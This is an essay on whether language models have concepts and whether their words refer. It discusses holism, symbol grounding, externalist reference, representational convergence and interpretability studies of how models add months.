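Mistakes are also a problem for Block's account of people. Suppose someone says that 57 + 65 = 5. They may be adding badly, or they may use "+" to mean a function that matches addition except for these two numbers. Saul Kripke asked what makes the difference. The person's actual role for "+" includes their tendency to say 5, so it can't tell us whether that tendency is an error. Block mentions describing an idealised role that leaves out errors, as the law of free fall leaves out friction, but says there is no agreement on how to do this. It would therefore be unfair to count this problem against models in particular.

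### Whether two people can share a concept

The difficulty of choosing which inferences count leads many supporters of conceptual roles to accept all of them, and so to accept holism. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that the result is absurd. Their *instability objection* runs roughly as follows:

1. The content of a person's concept depends on all of its relations to their other concepts.
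2. No two people's concepts stand in all the same relations.
3. So no two people have a concept with the same content.
4. Two people can communicate only if the concepts they use have the same content.
5. So no two people ever communicate.

The same reasoning applies to one person at different times. If Ana learns that Seattle's zoo has four elephants, her ELEPHANT becomes a different concept. If she used to think that dogs make good pets and now thinks they don't, she hasn't changed her mind about any one claim, because the claim she accepted involved a different DOG from the one she now rejects. The view also makes it harder to give psychological explanations that apply to many people. We say people reach for a glass because they are thirsty and believe there is water in it, but on this view no two of them share that belief.

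The second premise is hard to deny, and a language model would differ from any person in far more relations than two people do. But the conclusion in line 3 doesn't follow directly. The result of an election depends on every vote, yet changing one vote rarely changes the winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about meaning. Even if everything helps to determine a concept, we need a further assumption to conclude that any difference changes it. A holist who rejects that assumption still has to explain which differences do change a concept.

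Someone could also deny the first premise and say that only certain relations matter. Akeel Bilgrami holds that which ones matter depends on the context. When a host asks whether a guest takes sugar in their coffee, the only relevant beliefs are that sugar is sweet and looks and tastes a certain way, and they share those beliefs. This works less well for disagreements, which are by definition about something that one person believes and the other doesn't. Brandom's norms would give everyone the same relations. But if the norms included every inference that preserves truth, a rise in the price of gold could change the meaning of "gold" by making it wrong to infer that gold is worth less than platinum.

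Fodor preferred a theory on which a concept's content doesn't depend on its relations to other concepts. Block keeps conceptual role but adds a second factor, which is what the concept is about. Ana and a zookeeper can then disagree about elephants because both are thinking about elephants, even if their concepts have very different roles. This is probably the simplest reply in the case of people, but applying it to a model requires an account of what the model's concepts are about.

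### Similarity and its critics

Many holists deny the fourth premise and say that similar content is enough. Ana's CAT isn't quite the same as her neighbour's, but it is close enough for them to talk about cats. Brandom instead holds that communicating means keeping track of each other's commitments and entitlements. Fodor and Lepore replied that even this depends on an account of similar meanings, which nobody had supplied.

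They thought it would be hard to supply one. Any two things are similar in some respect. Even a cat and a tax return are similar if they are in the same house. So "similar" needs a standard. The natural one is that Ana and her neighbour share most of their beliefs about cats, such as that cats are mammals and make good pets. But they share those beliefs only if they have the same concepts MAMMAL and PET, and for a holist they don't, so the explanation is circular.

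The philosopher Paul Churchland had suggested measuring similarity in another way. He represented a person's concepts as points in a space, with similar concepts close together. Each dimension of the space stands for the activity of some group of neurons. Fodor and Lepore objected that someone has to choose the dimensions. If one is blueness and another is height, they define all the other concepts, and a supporter of such a space needs a reason to treat them as basic. Fodor and Lepore considered this a new form of the old problem of the analytic-synthetic distinction. They also objected that two people's spaces could have different numbers of dimensions, and that measuring distance within one space doesn't give us a way to compare points in different spaces.

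Churchland answered the second objection in 1998 with a mathematical way of comparing spaces that have different numbers of dimensions. A small invented example shows why it can be done. Suppose Ana's space has two dimensions and her neighbour's has three:

| | Ana | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| DOG | (0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| CAT | (0, 3) | (1, 1, 4) |
| BIRD | (4, 0) | (1, 5, 1) |

The distances can be matched even though none of the coordinates can. In both spaces, DOG is 3 units from CAT and 4 from BIRD, and CAT is 5 from BIRD. So we can say that the two spaces have the same structure without deciding what any dimension stands for. But we need to know which point in one space corresponds to which in the other. This is easy for word vectors because the words are the labels. For neurons, we would have to use what activates them, which reintroduces a link to the world.

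Grindrod and colleagues defend distributional models against the objection about dimensions. In a count model, a dimension records how often words occur near another word, which isn't itself a meaning, and in word2vec the individual dimensions have no obvious interpretation. So nobody has to defend a list of basic concepts. Researchers still have to choose how many dimensions to use, but they can test which number works best, whereas Churchland couldn't have used testing to explain why blueness should be basic.

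### A Hemingway story in a Gertrude Stein novel

These replies would be no use if the relations between words changed unpredictably whenever a model's training text changed. Grindrod and colleagues distinguish *absolute instability*, which is change in the positions of the points that represent words, from *differential instability*, which is change in the distances between those points. Rotating the whole space would cause a lot of absolute change but no differential change. They argue that only differential change could threaten communication, since a word's meaning in these models lies in its relations to other words. They measured differential instability by comparing the words nearest to a given word before and after adding text.

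They built their first model by counting words in Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words but a vocabulary of only 5,317. For each word, they counted every other word within ten places on either side. They then added Ernest Hemingway's story "A Clean, Well-Lighted Place", which has fewer than 1,500 words, and counted again.

Stein uses "know" 1,405 times and Hemingway adds 3 more. Every cosine in its list changed slightly. For example, the cosine with "understand" went from 0.9523 to 0.9528. The nine nearest words, which included "see", "think" and "feel", stayed in the same order. Stein uses "glass" only twice and Hemingway uses it five times, so its nearest words changed from "chandeliers", "prisms" and "brocade" in the novel to "saucer", "waiter" and "table" with the story added, since the story takes place in a café.

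The second test was larger. Grindrod and colleagues trained word2vec on 372,194 Wikipedia articles, about 143 million words, then trained it again on the same articles plus the whole Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which added another 21 million. "Atomism" appears 9 times in the Wikipedia sample and 662 times in the encyclopedia. The researchers chose "can" as an example of a common word.

| Word | Uses in first corpus | Uses added | Nearest words that stayed on the list |
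|---|---:|---:|---|
| know | 1,405 | 3 | 9 of 9, in the same order |
| glass | 2 | 5 | 0 of 9 |
| can | not stated | not stated | 10 of 10, with the last two swapped |
| atomism | 9 | 662 | 7 of 10 |

Grindrod and colleagues conclude that a word resists change roughly in proportion to how often and how consistently people use it. They see the changes that did occur as a point in the model's favour, because a model that put "glass" in the same place after reading about a café would have missed something. They also think that a large corpus stabilises even its rare words. Even if it contains little text about atomism, it contains plenty about the neighbouring words, which are therefore hard to move. They describe the list of neighbours for "atomism" as noticeably changed, but seven of the ten stayed even though the number of uses had grown more than seventyfold, which supports their view better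 than their description suggests.

The results for the novel are weaker evidence. Two uses of "glass" supply at most forty neighbouring words, so almost any addition would have changed its first list. The stability of "know" is also unsurprising, since the story made the corpus only 0.3% longer. The model also used raw counts, which very common words dominate, which is probably why "it" was the second most similar word to "know". The larger test avoids most of these problems, but word2vec starts from random values, so two runs on the same text give different vectors. With only one model for each corpus, we can't tell how much of the change for "atomism" came from the encyclopedia. Other researchers have found that models of larger corpora tend to be more stable.

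### How similar is similar enough

A critic can still ask how similar two people's meanings must be for communication to succeed. Grindrod and colleagues offer two answers. The first is that communication succeeds by degrees, and we notice a failure only when it makes a difference. Suppose a guest says she likes peas, and the cook serves marrowfat peas, which she doesn't like. The two had slightly different concepts of peas all along, but nobody would have found out if the cook had served garden peas. The second answer is that there may be a threshold, and if so, we should look for it by observing when people complain of being misunderstood rather than by examining the structure of the model.

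Both answers apply to a person talking to a chat assistant, but the experiments don't show that the two would be similar enough. In the larger test, the second corpus was about 87% the same text as the first, so it was more like the same speaker after reading some philosophy than a second speaker with a different life. A better test of sharing would train models on two corpora with no text in common and compare their lists. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, expects large models trained on similar data to form similar representations, and points out that they all give the same answer about the capital of France. That is an easy case, since even Block's lookup table could answer the question.

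Comparing a model with people directly is harder, because nobody has a list of a person's nearest neighbours. The closest substitute is to ask people which things are alike. The study of everyday objects used LLaMA's activations to predict which object people would pick as the odd one out. The predictions were well above chance, but well below the best accuracy possible given how often people disagree with each other. By that measure, the model's concepts of objects are only partly like ours.

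Agreement about what follows from a word may also matter more than agreement about which words are near it. In both of the larger models, the second-nearest word to "can" was "must", with a cosine of about 0.89. The words are close because people use them in the same places, as in "you can leave now" and "you must leave now". But only the first sentence leaves the listener free to stay. A person and a model could agree about which words are near "can" and still disagree about what follows from it. To find out whether they share the concept in Block's sense, we would have to give both sentences that contain "can" and compare the conclusions they draw.

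## What a model's concepts are about

Even if a person and a model drew all the same conclusions from "Rex is a dog", we would still have to ask what makes the model's state for "dog" about dogs. *Reference* is the relation between a word or concept and the thing it is about. A training corpus contains relations between words, but it doesn't contain the dogs that the word "dog" refers to. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how symbols could be about anything for a system that has access only to other symbols, which he called the *symbol grounding problem*.

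### From a dictionary to a bare pattern

Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition consists of more words the learner doesn't know, and looking those up leads to others and eventually back to the start. Millière and Buckner point out that a model trained only on text seems to be in the same position. It can learn which tokens tend to follow which without connecting any of them to anything outside the text.

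Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It manages small talk. But then a bear chases the islander, who grabs sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus has nothing useful to send, because it has never come across a bear or a stick. Bender and Koller conclude that nobody can learn meaning from the form of language alone.

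The bear example has held up less well than the rest of the story, because a chat assistant trained on far more than two people's small talk can give sensible advice about bears. But good advice doesn't show that the assistant's word "bear" refers to bears, and someone who agrees with Bender and Koller can say it is still only arranging symbols well.

The mathematician Max Newman had made a more general version of the problem exact in 1928, in reply to Bertrand Russell's claim that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose that a text uses three names and one verb, and that all it tells us is that blick gorps dax, that dax gorps wug, and that no other pair gorps. Here are two things the text could be about:

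| Word | In a house | In the solar system |
|---|---|---|
| blick | the dog | Mercury |
| dax | the cat | Venus |
| wug | the mouse | Earth |
| gorps | chases | is the next planet inward from |

If the dog chases the cat, the cat chases the mouse and there is no other chasing, the text is true of the house. It is also true of these three planets. Newman's point was that we don't even need a sensible relation. If we define "gorps" to hold between a teaspoon and the number nine, between nine and Napoleon, and between no other pair, the text is true of those three things too. If any list of pairs counts as a relation, we can learn from the pattern only how many things there are.

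Hilary Putnam later showed that fixing the things doesn't help. Let π be any reshuffling of them. We give each name a new referent, and adjust the verb to match:

new referent of a name = π(old referent)

π(*x*) gorps π(*y*) in the new sense exactly when *x* gorps *y* in the old sense

In the house, "blick" could refer to the cat, "dax" to the mouse and "wug" to the dog. If "gorps" then held between the cat and the mouse and between the mouse and the dog, every sentence that was true would stay true. There are six ways to shuffle three things and 3,628,800 ways to shuffle ten.

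David Lewis replied that some relations are more natural than others. Chasing is a real relation between animals, while the relation that links a teaspoon to nine is just a list of pairs. If reference favours natural relations, nearly all of the reshufflings are ruled out. The planet interpretation remains, but adding that blick barks would rule it out too. A corpus with thousands of words may well have only one natural subject matter, so Newman's argument is much weaker for real text than for three made-up names. But Lewis concedes Newman's main point, since naturalness is not part of the pattern itself.

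Putnam directed his argument at human language too. If we add that "dog" refers to dogs because dogs cause us to use the word, he could reinterpret "cause" along with every other word. So anyone who uses the argument against language models has to explain why it doesn't apply to people. The obvious explanation is that people have causal contact with dogs, whether or not they describe it.

### Ants with our statistics

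Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, gives a probabilistic version of the argument. He treats a language as a one-to-one match between a set of concepts and a set of words. Grammar and the meanings of the concepts affect how likely each word is in each context. A language model learns only these probabilities, whereas people also learn the match.

Nissani then imagines a second community, perhaps of intelligent ants, that shares none of our concepts. He assumes the ants have as many concepts as we do, with approximately the same conditional probabilities. Since the choice of words is arbitrary, he also lets them use our words. Training a model on our text can't determine whether a given word expresses our concept or the ants', because both fit the probabilities equally well. Nissani concludes that the words a model learns are "totally detached from their concepts".

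The premise that the ants' probabilities could equal ours is open to challenge. Nissani supports it with the truism that whatever exists is possible. Our probabilities exist, so they are possible, but it doesn't follow that creatures with completely different concepts could have them too. On his own account, the probabilities come partly from what the concepts mean. "Ski" is more likely near "December" than near "August" because of snow. To match us, the ants would need twelve concepts related in a circle, as the months are, another that relates to those twelve as skiing does to the months, and so on through the whole vocabulary and every context. Ants whose concepts fitted ours that closely might share some of them. Newman's method would supply a second set of things that fits, but it gives no reason to think any creature's concepts would be about that set.

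Nissani also draws a conclusion about what a model's words mean from what the model could learn. But the model learned its probabilities from our text, not the ants', and that may be enough to determine whose concepts its words express, even if the probabilities were equal.

### Peano and the ants at the picnic

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) argue that a word's history can make it refer to something. They describe a student, Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads a one-sentence article: "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Luke texts this news to a friend. But Gödel proved it, so Luke has said something false about Peano. If ants happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like the same sentence, they wouldn't have said anything about anyone.

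Luke has never met Peano, couldn't pick him out, and has only one substantial belief about him, which fits Gödel better. When Luke says "Peano," the name still refers to Peano, because he learned it from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. This account of reference is *externalist*, meaning that a word's reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

Putnam's best-known example supports the same point with the word "water". On a distant planet, Twin Earth, the stuff in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew any chemistry, people on both planets believed the same things about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the substances people had been using it for. The two communities could have produced identical text. This is as close as one can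 plausibly get to Nissani's two communities, and it shows that people's words can have definite referents even if the people couldn't tell the possible referents apart.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to language models. The strings in a corpus have histories of use that connect them with things, even if a model can't trace those histories. The question is whether the model belongs to a linguistic community in the relevant sense. They see some reason to think it does, since it uses language in ordinary ways, but they don't claim to have a decisive argument.

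A better reason to think a model's words refer to things is that its output depends on the text it was trained on. If everyone had called Peano "Kreisel", the model would have written "Kreisel", while the ants would have left the same trail. Looking like ordinary language can't be enough, because the ants' trail did too.

### Whether a model has to intend to refer

Saul Kripke, who developed the historical account of names, added the condition that someone who hears a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. A man who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to his pet aardvark gets the name from the usual source, but he isn't using it to talk about the emperor. If a model has no intentions, it seems unable to meet this condition.

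Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can't involve much. Luke's one belief about Peano is that he proved the theorem, which Gödel really proved. If Luke's word referred to whoever fit that belief, it would refer to Gödel, not Peano. Luke needs at most a general intention to use words as his community does, which he may never have put into words. Mandelkern and Linzen see no clear argument that a model couldn't have that intention.

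Other accounts don't require the intention. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch argues that a model's design can replace it, because training a model to reproduce past usage ensures the continuity that Kripke wanted. Pepp thinks that reference can be passed on through mechanical repetition without any intention, and cites involuntary reference and children's use of language. Lederman and Mahowald compare a model to a photocopier. A copy of a book has meaning even though the photocopier has no intentions, and a model's output could similarly get its meaning from text people wrote. They call this view *bibliotechnism*.

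Koch's proposal can account for the aardvark example. If a user says she has an aardvark called Napoleon and asks what Napoleon eats, a model that continues established usage should mention termites, because in this conversation the user has established "Napoleon" as the name of her aardvark.

New names are harder for the historical account to explain. Models seem able to name things they have just made, such as the parts of a picture composed of keyboard characters. Nobody has used these names before, so they can't get their reference from earlier use. Lederman and Mahowald answer that we can credit a model with an intention to refer if doing so gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour. Pepp suggests that a model might instead have a more basic ability to have a particular object in mind. Both replies require a model to do more than copy words, so the simplest version of the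 historical account covers only the words a model has borrowed.

### The case for meaningless outputs

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) accept externalism but deny that history can replace intentions. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, but what she said still seems false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. If a model produced the sentence without such an intention, nothing would determine what "bat" meant.

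They think a model can't have the intention, partly because the letters of "bat" get the same vector whichever meaning the word has. That is true of the stored embedding, but by the later layers the contextual vector for "bat" in a passage about flying mammals can differ from the one in a report on a cricket match. Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar objection about names: if most of the text about people called Muhammad concerns a famous boxer, the name might refer to the boxer even in a model's reply to a different Muhammad about his credit score. The same reply applies. It is weaker when a model produces "A bat is stuck in the window" with no context, and perhaps there is then no answer to which kind of bat the sentence is about.

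Their more general argument doesn't depend on ambiguity. They imagine that the community that wrote the corpus spoke English*, a language with the grammar of English but very different meanings. If the text had the same statistics, training would produce the same weights and outputs. They take this to show that the outputs don't depend on what the text means. An externalist can accept that the weights would be the same and say that the words would then refer to whatever they refer to in English*, just as "water" refers to a different substance on Twin Earth. The case shows where the two views differ but gives neither side a reason to change its position.

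Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that we read meaning into a chatbot's output by treating it as if a competent speaker had produced it, and that we often learn something true by doing so. Cappelen and Dever (2025), by contrast, treat ChatGPT's understanding of a question about the capital of France as something we observe, and they deny in *Going Whole Hog* that there is a symbol grounding problem. But their opponents say we only read that understanding into ChatGPT, so the example won't persuade anyone who doesn't already accept that ChatGPT understands.

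### From words to concepts

Even if a model's words refer to things in the world, its concepts may not. A photocopy of a book about dogs contains words that refer to dogs, but the photocopier has no concept of a dog. Mandelkern and Linzen deliberately limit their argument to words. For a model to have a concept of a dog, some state inside it must be about dogs.

Patrick Butlin asked in 2021 whether a machine that deals with the world only through text could share our concepts. People often acquire concepts from one another through language. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still think about elms, because they defer to people who can. Butlin thought that chatbots could acquire concepts this way but that bare language models couldn't, because the two have different functions. A medical chatbot succeeds only if it is right about the patient's rash, so it needs states that track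 rashes. A bare model succeeds if it continues the text in a likely way, so it needs to track only words.

On one view, a state is about whatever it has the function of tracking, which gives a standard by which the state can be wrong. Millière and Buckner describe how Mollo and Millière apply this view to training. Evolution gives a frog's visual cells a function by favouring frogs that catch flies. Similarly, training on people's preferences favours internal states that contribute to factually accurate answers. Those states could then have the function of representing facts about the world, even in a model that has never processed an image.

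This is the most promising account of how a model's concepts could be about things, because it concerns the states themselves and doesn't require the model to have intentions already. But raters reward answers that seem accurate to them. If they all share a misconception, training favours a state that matches it, and it is hard to tell whether that state's function is to track the facts or what raters believe. Training depends more on the facts when someone checks the answer or a program has to run. Another difficulty is that most of a model's states form in pretraining, so a defender of this account has to say that post-training gives an existing state a new function by keeping it.

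A correspondence between a model's states and the world isn't enough to make those states about the world, because Newman showed that such correspondences are easy to find. Millière and Buckner say that the system's success must also depend on exploiting the correspondence. The network trained on lists of Othello moves seems to meet this condition. When researchers changed its internal record of one square, its next move changed to one that would be legal on the altered board. But the lists of moves fit a board and its mirror image equally well, so nothing in the network could determine which physical corner is "a1". To find that out, we would have to look at how the players who recorded the games used the label.

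### What text carries about the world

Experiments can answer the separate question of how much of the world's structure text contains. In 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,400 words. The human ratings came from two existing collections, with 829 and 3,500 participants. The ratings covered properties such as how emotionally arousing a word is, how far people experience the thing by sight or smell, and how much they use their hands or feet with it. Models agreed with people most about properties unrelated to the senses or movement, less about sensory ones and least about movement. Text therefore captures some properties better than others, and a text-trained model's concept of justice may be closer to ours than its concept of kicking is.

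Another line of work compares text models with image models. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on a shared representation of reality as they get better. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. For each item, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, and counted how many items were on both lists:

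score = (number of shared neighbours) / *k*, with *k* = 10

The average score across all items was higher for stronger language models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also supports convergence and reports that what the two kinds of model share reflects subtle distinctions people make.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with many more items to choose from. With 1,024 items, one pair of models scored 0.135, meaning they shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. With 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. Pairs of language models and pairs of vision models kept far more of their agreement.

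The reason seems to be that a small collection has few good neighbours for any item, so both models pick the same ones. In a large collection, a vision model can find a car photographed from the same angle, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. Both are good matches, but they are different items. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours at 1% of the collection, so that it grew as the collection did, the score stayed stable. The two models group items into similar broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

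Longer captions didn't make text and image models agree as closely as vision models agree with each other. On a standard collection of labelled photographs, agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. Text and image models reached 83% to 92% of the agreement found between vision models on a measure that mostly reflects the broadest differences between items, but only 51% to 58% on one that compares the whole ordering of similarities.

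Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models. Among newer models, higher scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks no longer went with a closer match to the vision model, although the trend partly continued for tests closer to next-word prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) adds that researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, which hides where in the networks the agreement arises.

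These criticisms seriously weaken the case for convergence but do much less to weaken the case for reference. A mechanic and a painter may disagree about which cars are most alike even though both are thinking about cars. The broad agreement is the useful result for understanding what a model's concepts are about, because it shows that text preserves some of the same categories as photographs.

It doesn't show that structure alone could pick out those categories, since the researchers already knew which caption went with which image. In 2025, Schnaus and colleagues tried to match image and text categories without that knowledge, using only the similarities within each set. If this works, those similarities are enough to identify the correct pairing among millions of others, and Newman's worry is less serious in practice than in principle. But Koepke and colleagues point out that these experiments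 used small collections of 100 categories, and they doubt that such results extend to realistic data.

### Adding pictures

Many current chat assistants process images as well as text, which gives them some advantages over text-only models. In the study of word ratings, models with visual training were closer to people on properties related to vision. A model that can process photographs can also use them to sort the animals in a park, which a text-only model can't do. And a photograph of a dog is more directly connected to the dog than a sentence about it is, because light from the dog produced the photograph, while the sentence depends on the writer's beliefs and choice of words.

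But a network also receives images as numbers. Learning that "dog" goes with certain patterns of pixels adds relations between inputs, and Newman's argument applies to those relations too. This is why Mollo and Millière hold that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. A network could learn to match captions with pictures without having any states whose function is to represent anything about dogs correctly.

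Pictures wouldn't determine what "water" refers to either, since H₂O and XYZ look the same. If a model trained on photographs of rivers has a concept of one and not the other, that is because of the planet where people took the photographs.

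## The levels at which a model's concepts can be explained

Even if a model's concept NOVEMBER is about November, that doesn't explain how the model uses it. Suppose the model continues "Five months after November is" with "April". Someone could explain this by citing the calendar, a method of calculation, some activations, some weights, the training text or what the model knows. The kind of thing an explanation cites determines its *level*. Explanations at different levels can all be right, just as a car can stop both because the driver saw a red light and because the brake pads gripped the discs.

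### Marr's cash register

The best-known list of levels comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who published it in 1982. Marr used the example of a cash register, which He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) also use to explain the levels. At the level of the task, which Marr called "computational", the register adds prices. Marr also wanted this level to cover why addition is the right operation. For instance, a customer who buys nothing should pay nothing, and the order of the goods shouldn't change the total. At the level of representation and algorithm, the register might use decimal numbers, adding the last digits first and carrying, or it might use binary. At the level of implementation, gears or a silicon chip carry out those steps.

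Nobody chose the algorithm that a trained network uses, and it isn't obvious which parts of the network belong to which of Marr's levels. The weights could be the implementation, because they carry out some procedure. Or they could be the algorithm, because they specify every multiplication, and the chips would then be the implementation. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) takes the second view, and adds that we understand the chips and the multiplications well but still fail to predict many of a model's abilities. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) calls this way of applying the levels trivial. The same list of multiplications, with different numbers, would describe a model with no concept of months.

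Features are just as hard to assign to a level. A feature is a pattern in the activations, which suggests implementation, but it represents something, which suggests the middle level, that of representations and algorithms. So researchers disagree about where mechanistic interpretability belongs. Davies and Khakzar put it at the middle level, and *Language Model Behavior* (2023) does roughly the same, reserving implementation for physical circuits and the rules that adjust neurons in training. But He and colleagues think most of this research has concentrated on implementation. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) also treats the artificial neurons as the implementation, and puts studies of what information they encode at that level. Some of these works would therefore class a probe for whether a subject is plural as research on the algorithm, and others as research on the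 implementation.

Researchers also disagree about simpler methods such as *feature attribution*, which scores how much each word of the input contributed to an output. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) places it at the algorithmic level, while Davies and Khakzar compare it to behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour without referring to internal states.

Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, apply the levels differently again. For a system that learns to play Atari games, they count the learning method as the algorithm, and the network's design and training settings as the implementation. That scheme has no separate level for the procedure the trained network ends up using. But they also point out that the levels can be applied again to one part of a system, which removes much of the disagreement. For example, neurons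 can implement addition and themselves be implemented by chips. Saying what an explanation refers to is usually clearer than arguing about whether it counts as implementation.

### Origins and reasons

Marr's levels all concern how a system operates. A system can also be explained by its *origin*, meaning what made it that way. Karkada and colleagues explained the circle of months this way, tracing it to how often month names occur together in text. Tomaso Poggio, who worked on an early version of the levels with Marr, later argued for adding learning as a level of its own.

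An explanation by origin can be correct and still not explain what a model does. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports the circle of months in GPT-2. But GPT-2 answered only 10 of 144 questions like the one about November correctly, and random guessing would get about 12 right. The statistics of text may explain why GPT-2 has the circle, but GPT-2 evidently can't use it to answer these questions. The statistics do predict that other models will arrange the months in the same way if they learn from similar text. To use this explanation to change the arrangement, someone would have to change the text, and deleting the entries for pairs of months wasn't enough.

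Marr's scheme also leaves out explanations based on beliefs and reasons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this kind of explanation the *intentional stance*. We treat a system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett contrasted this with the *design stance*, in which we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven because someone set it for seven, and the *physical stance*, in which we would calculate how the clock's parts move. The intentional stance resembles Marr's task level because both ignore the mechanism. But we can describe a task, such as the cash register's, without attributing any beliefs to the system.

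### Turning November into April

If we number the months from 1 to 12, the task is to add the interval to the starting month and subtract 12 until the result is 12 or less. For five months after November, the sum is 11 + 5 = 16, so the answer is 4, or April. This description defines the correct answer, so researchers can use it to compare models that work in different ways. Engels and colleagues tested all twelve starting months with intervals of one to twelve months. Llama 3 8B answered 143 of the 144 questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 125.

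The description doesn't predict the errors, though. Both models did very badly on sums written as "5 + 3 (mod 7)", which ask for the same kind of calculation. Wording matters too. Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, report that Llama 3.1 8B got 95% of such month questions right. Another team, which phrased them differently, got 82% from the same model. (Haim and McNamee also considered only the names of months as possible answers.)

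One algorithm that would solve the task is to turn a circle, like moving the hand of a clock. If December is at 0° and each month is 30° further on, November is at 330°. Five months are a turn of 150°, which brings us to 480°, or 120°, where April is. A network can't turn a hand, but it can get the same result by multiplying and adding. If θ is the angle of the starting month and φ is the turn, the new position is

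cos(θ + φ) = cos θ cos φ − sin θ sin φ

sin(θ + φ) = sin θ cos φ + cos θ sin φ

For November, (cos θ, sin θ) is about (0.87, −0.5), and for a turn of five months, (cos φ, sin φ) is about (−0.87, 0.5). The formulas give (−0.5, 0.87), which is April's position. Earlier research had found small networks that use circles this way after training only on sums of this kind.

To test whether the larger models used their circle of months, Engels and colleagues moved the starting month to another month's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. If the models used the circle, they should then answer as if the prompt had named the other month. In early layers, this intervention had almost as much effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other month. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circle was a fundamental unit of the computation.

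The experiment is good evidence that the models read the starting month from the circle, but much weaker evidence that they add by turning it. They could add in some other way, just as a person can read the month off a round calendar and then count on their fingers.

It is also unclear whether the model treats the circle as continuous. The evidence concerns weekdays, which form a similar circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that moving an activation along a curve through the days changes the output smoothly and in order, while moving it in a straight line produces much less natural outputs. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, however, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation in an early layer instead of a late one, and the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days, as if the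 model had seven separate states.

A point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday might have stood for midnight, and Engels and colleagues had found that "very late on Tuesday" does shift the activation towards Wednesday. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that times of day have such an effect, but clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3°, when neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases like "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the activation along the circle also had almost no effect on what hour the model predicted for a train. So the fact that some features lie on a circle doesn't show that the points between them mean anything to the model. (Adding whole months doesn't require such points.)

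### Adding in base ten

If a model added months by moving around a circle, "four months after November" should be no harder than "four months after January", since a circle has no beginning. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B did much worse when the count went past December. With intervals of up to 24 months, the model was always right when the starting month's number plus the interval was 12 or less, but only 55% of the time when the sum was more than 12. For sums of exactly 16, such as "five months after November" (11 + 5), it was right 75% of the time.

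To find where the model combines the month and the interval, the researchers then searched the last position in the prompt for a small set of directions that carried the starting month. Replacing the values along these directions with values from another prompt should make the model answer as if the starting month had changed. This worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18, and about 80 percentage points less often just after it. From that point on, the same method could change the answer itself. But probes didn't reliably find a circle for the answer at the last position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had combined the month and the interval.

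Feucht and colleagues propose that the model first adds ordinary numbers, then turns the sum into a month. They tested this by moving activations between prompts. When they moved the state for the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", the month for 14. When they moved a state from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Counting both kinds of answer, this worked more than 60% of the time.

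The model does calculate with circles, but the circles that represent the sum repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 20 numbers instead of every 12. They suit decimal numbers rather than the calendar. On the circle that repeats every 10, the sum 16 has the same position as 6 and 26. The circle that repeats every 20 separates 16 from 26, and the one that repeats every 2 helps to separate it from 15 and 17.

This account also explains many of the model's errors. When asked for the month twenty months after October, the model gave the wrong answer. The correct sum is 30, which corresponds to June. When the researchers moved internal states from questions the model had answered wrongly into ordinary addition problems, the correct sum appeared in 63% of cases. The model had often added correctly and then failed to find the right month, which a description of the task would not lead us to expect.

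Feucht and colleagues studied only Llama 3.1 8B in this detail, and caution that other models may work differently. Some broader evidence, though, suggests that models process the question before they form the answer. Haim and McNamee added vectors to the activations of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models to change either the starting month or the answer. Changing the starting month worked mainly in the first two-thirds of the layers, and changing the answer worked mainly in the last third. This matters for altering what a model says, because the same kind of edit can succeed in one layer and do almost nothing in another.

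### Twenty-eight neurons

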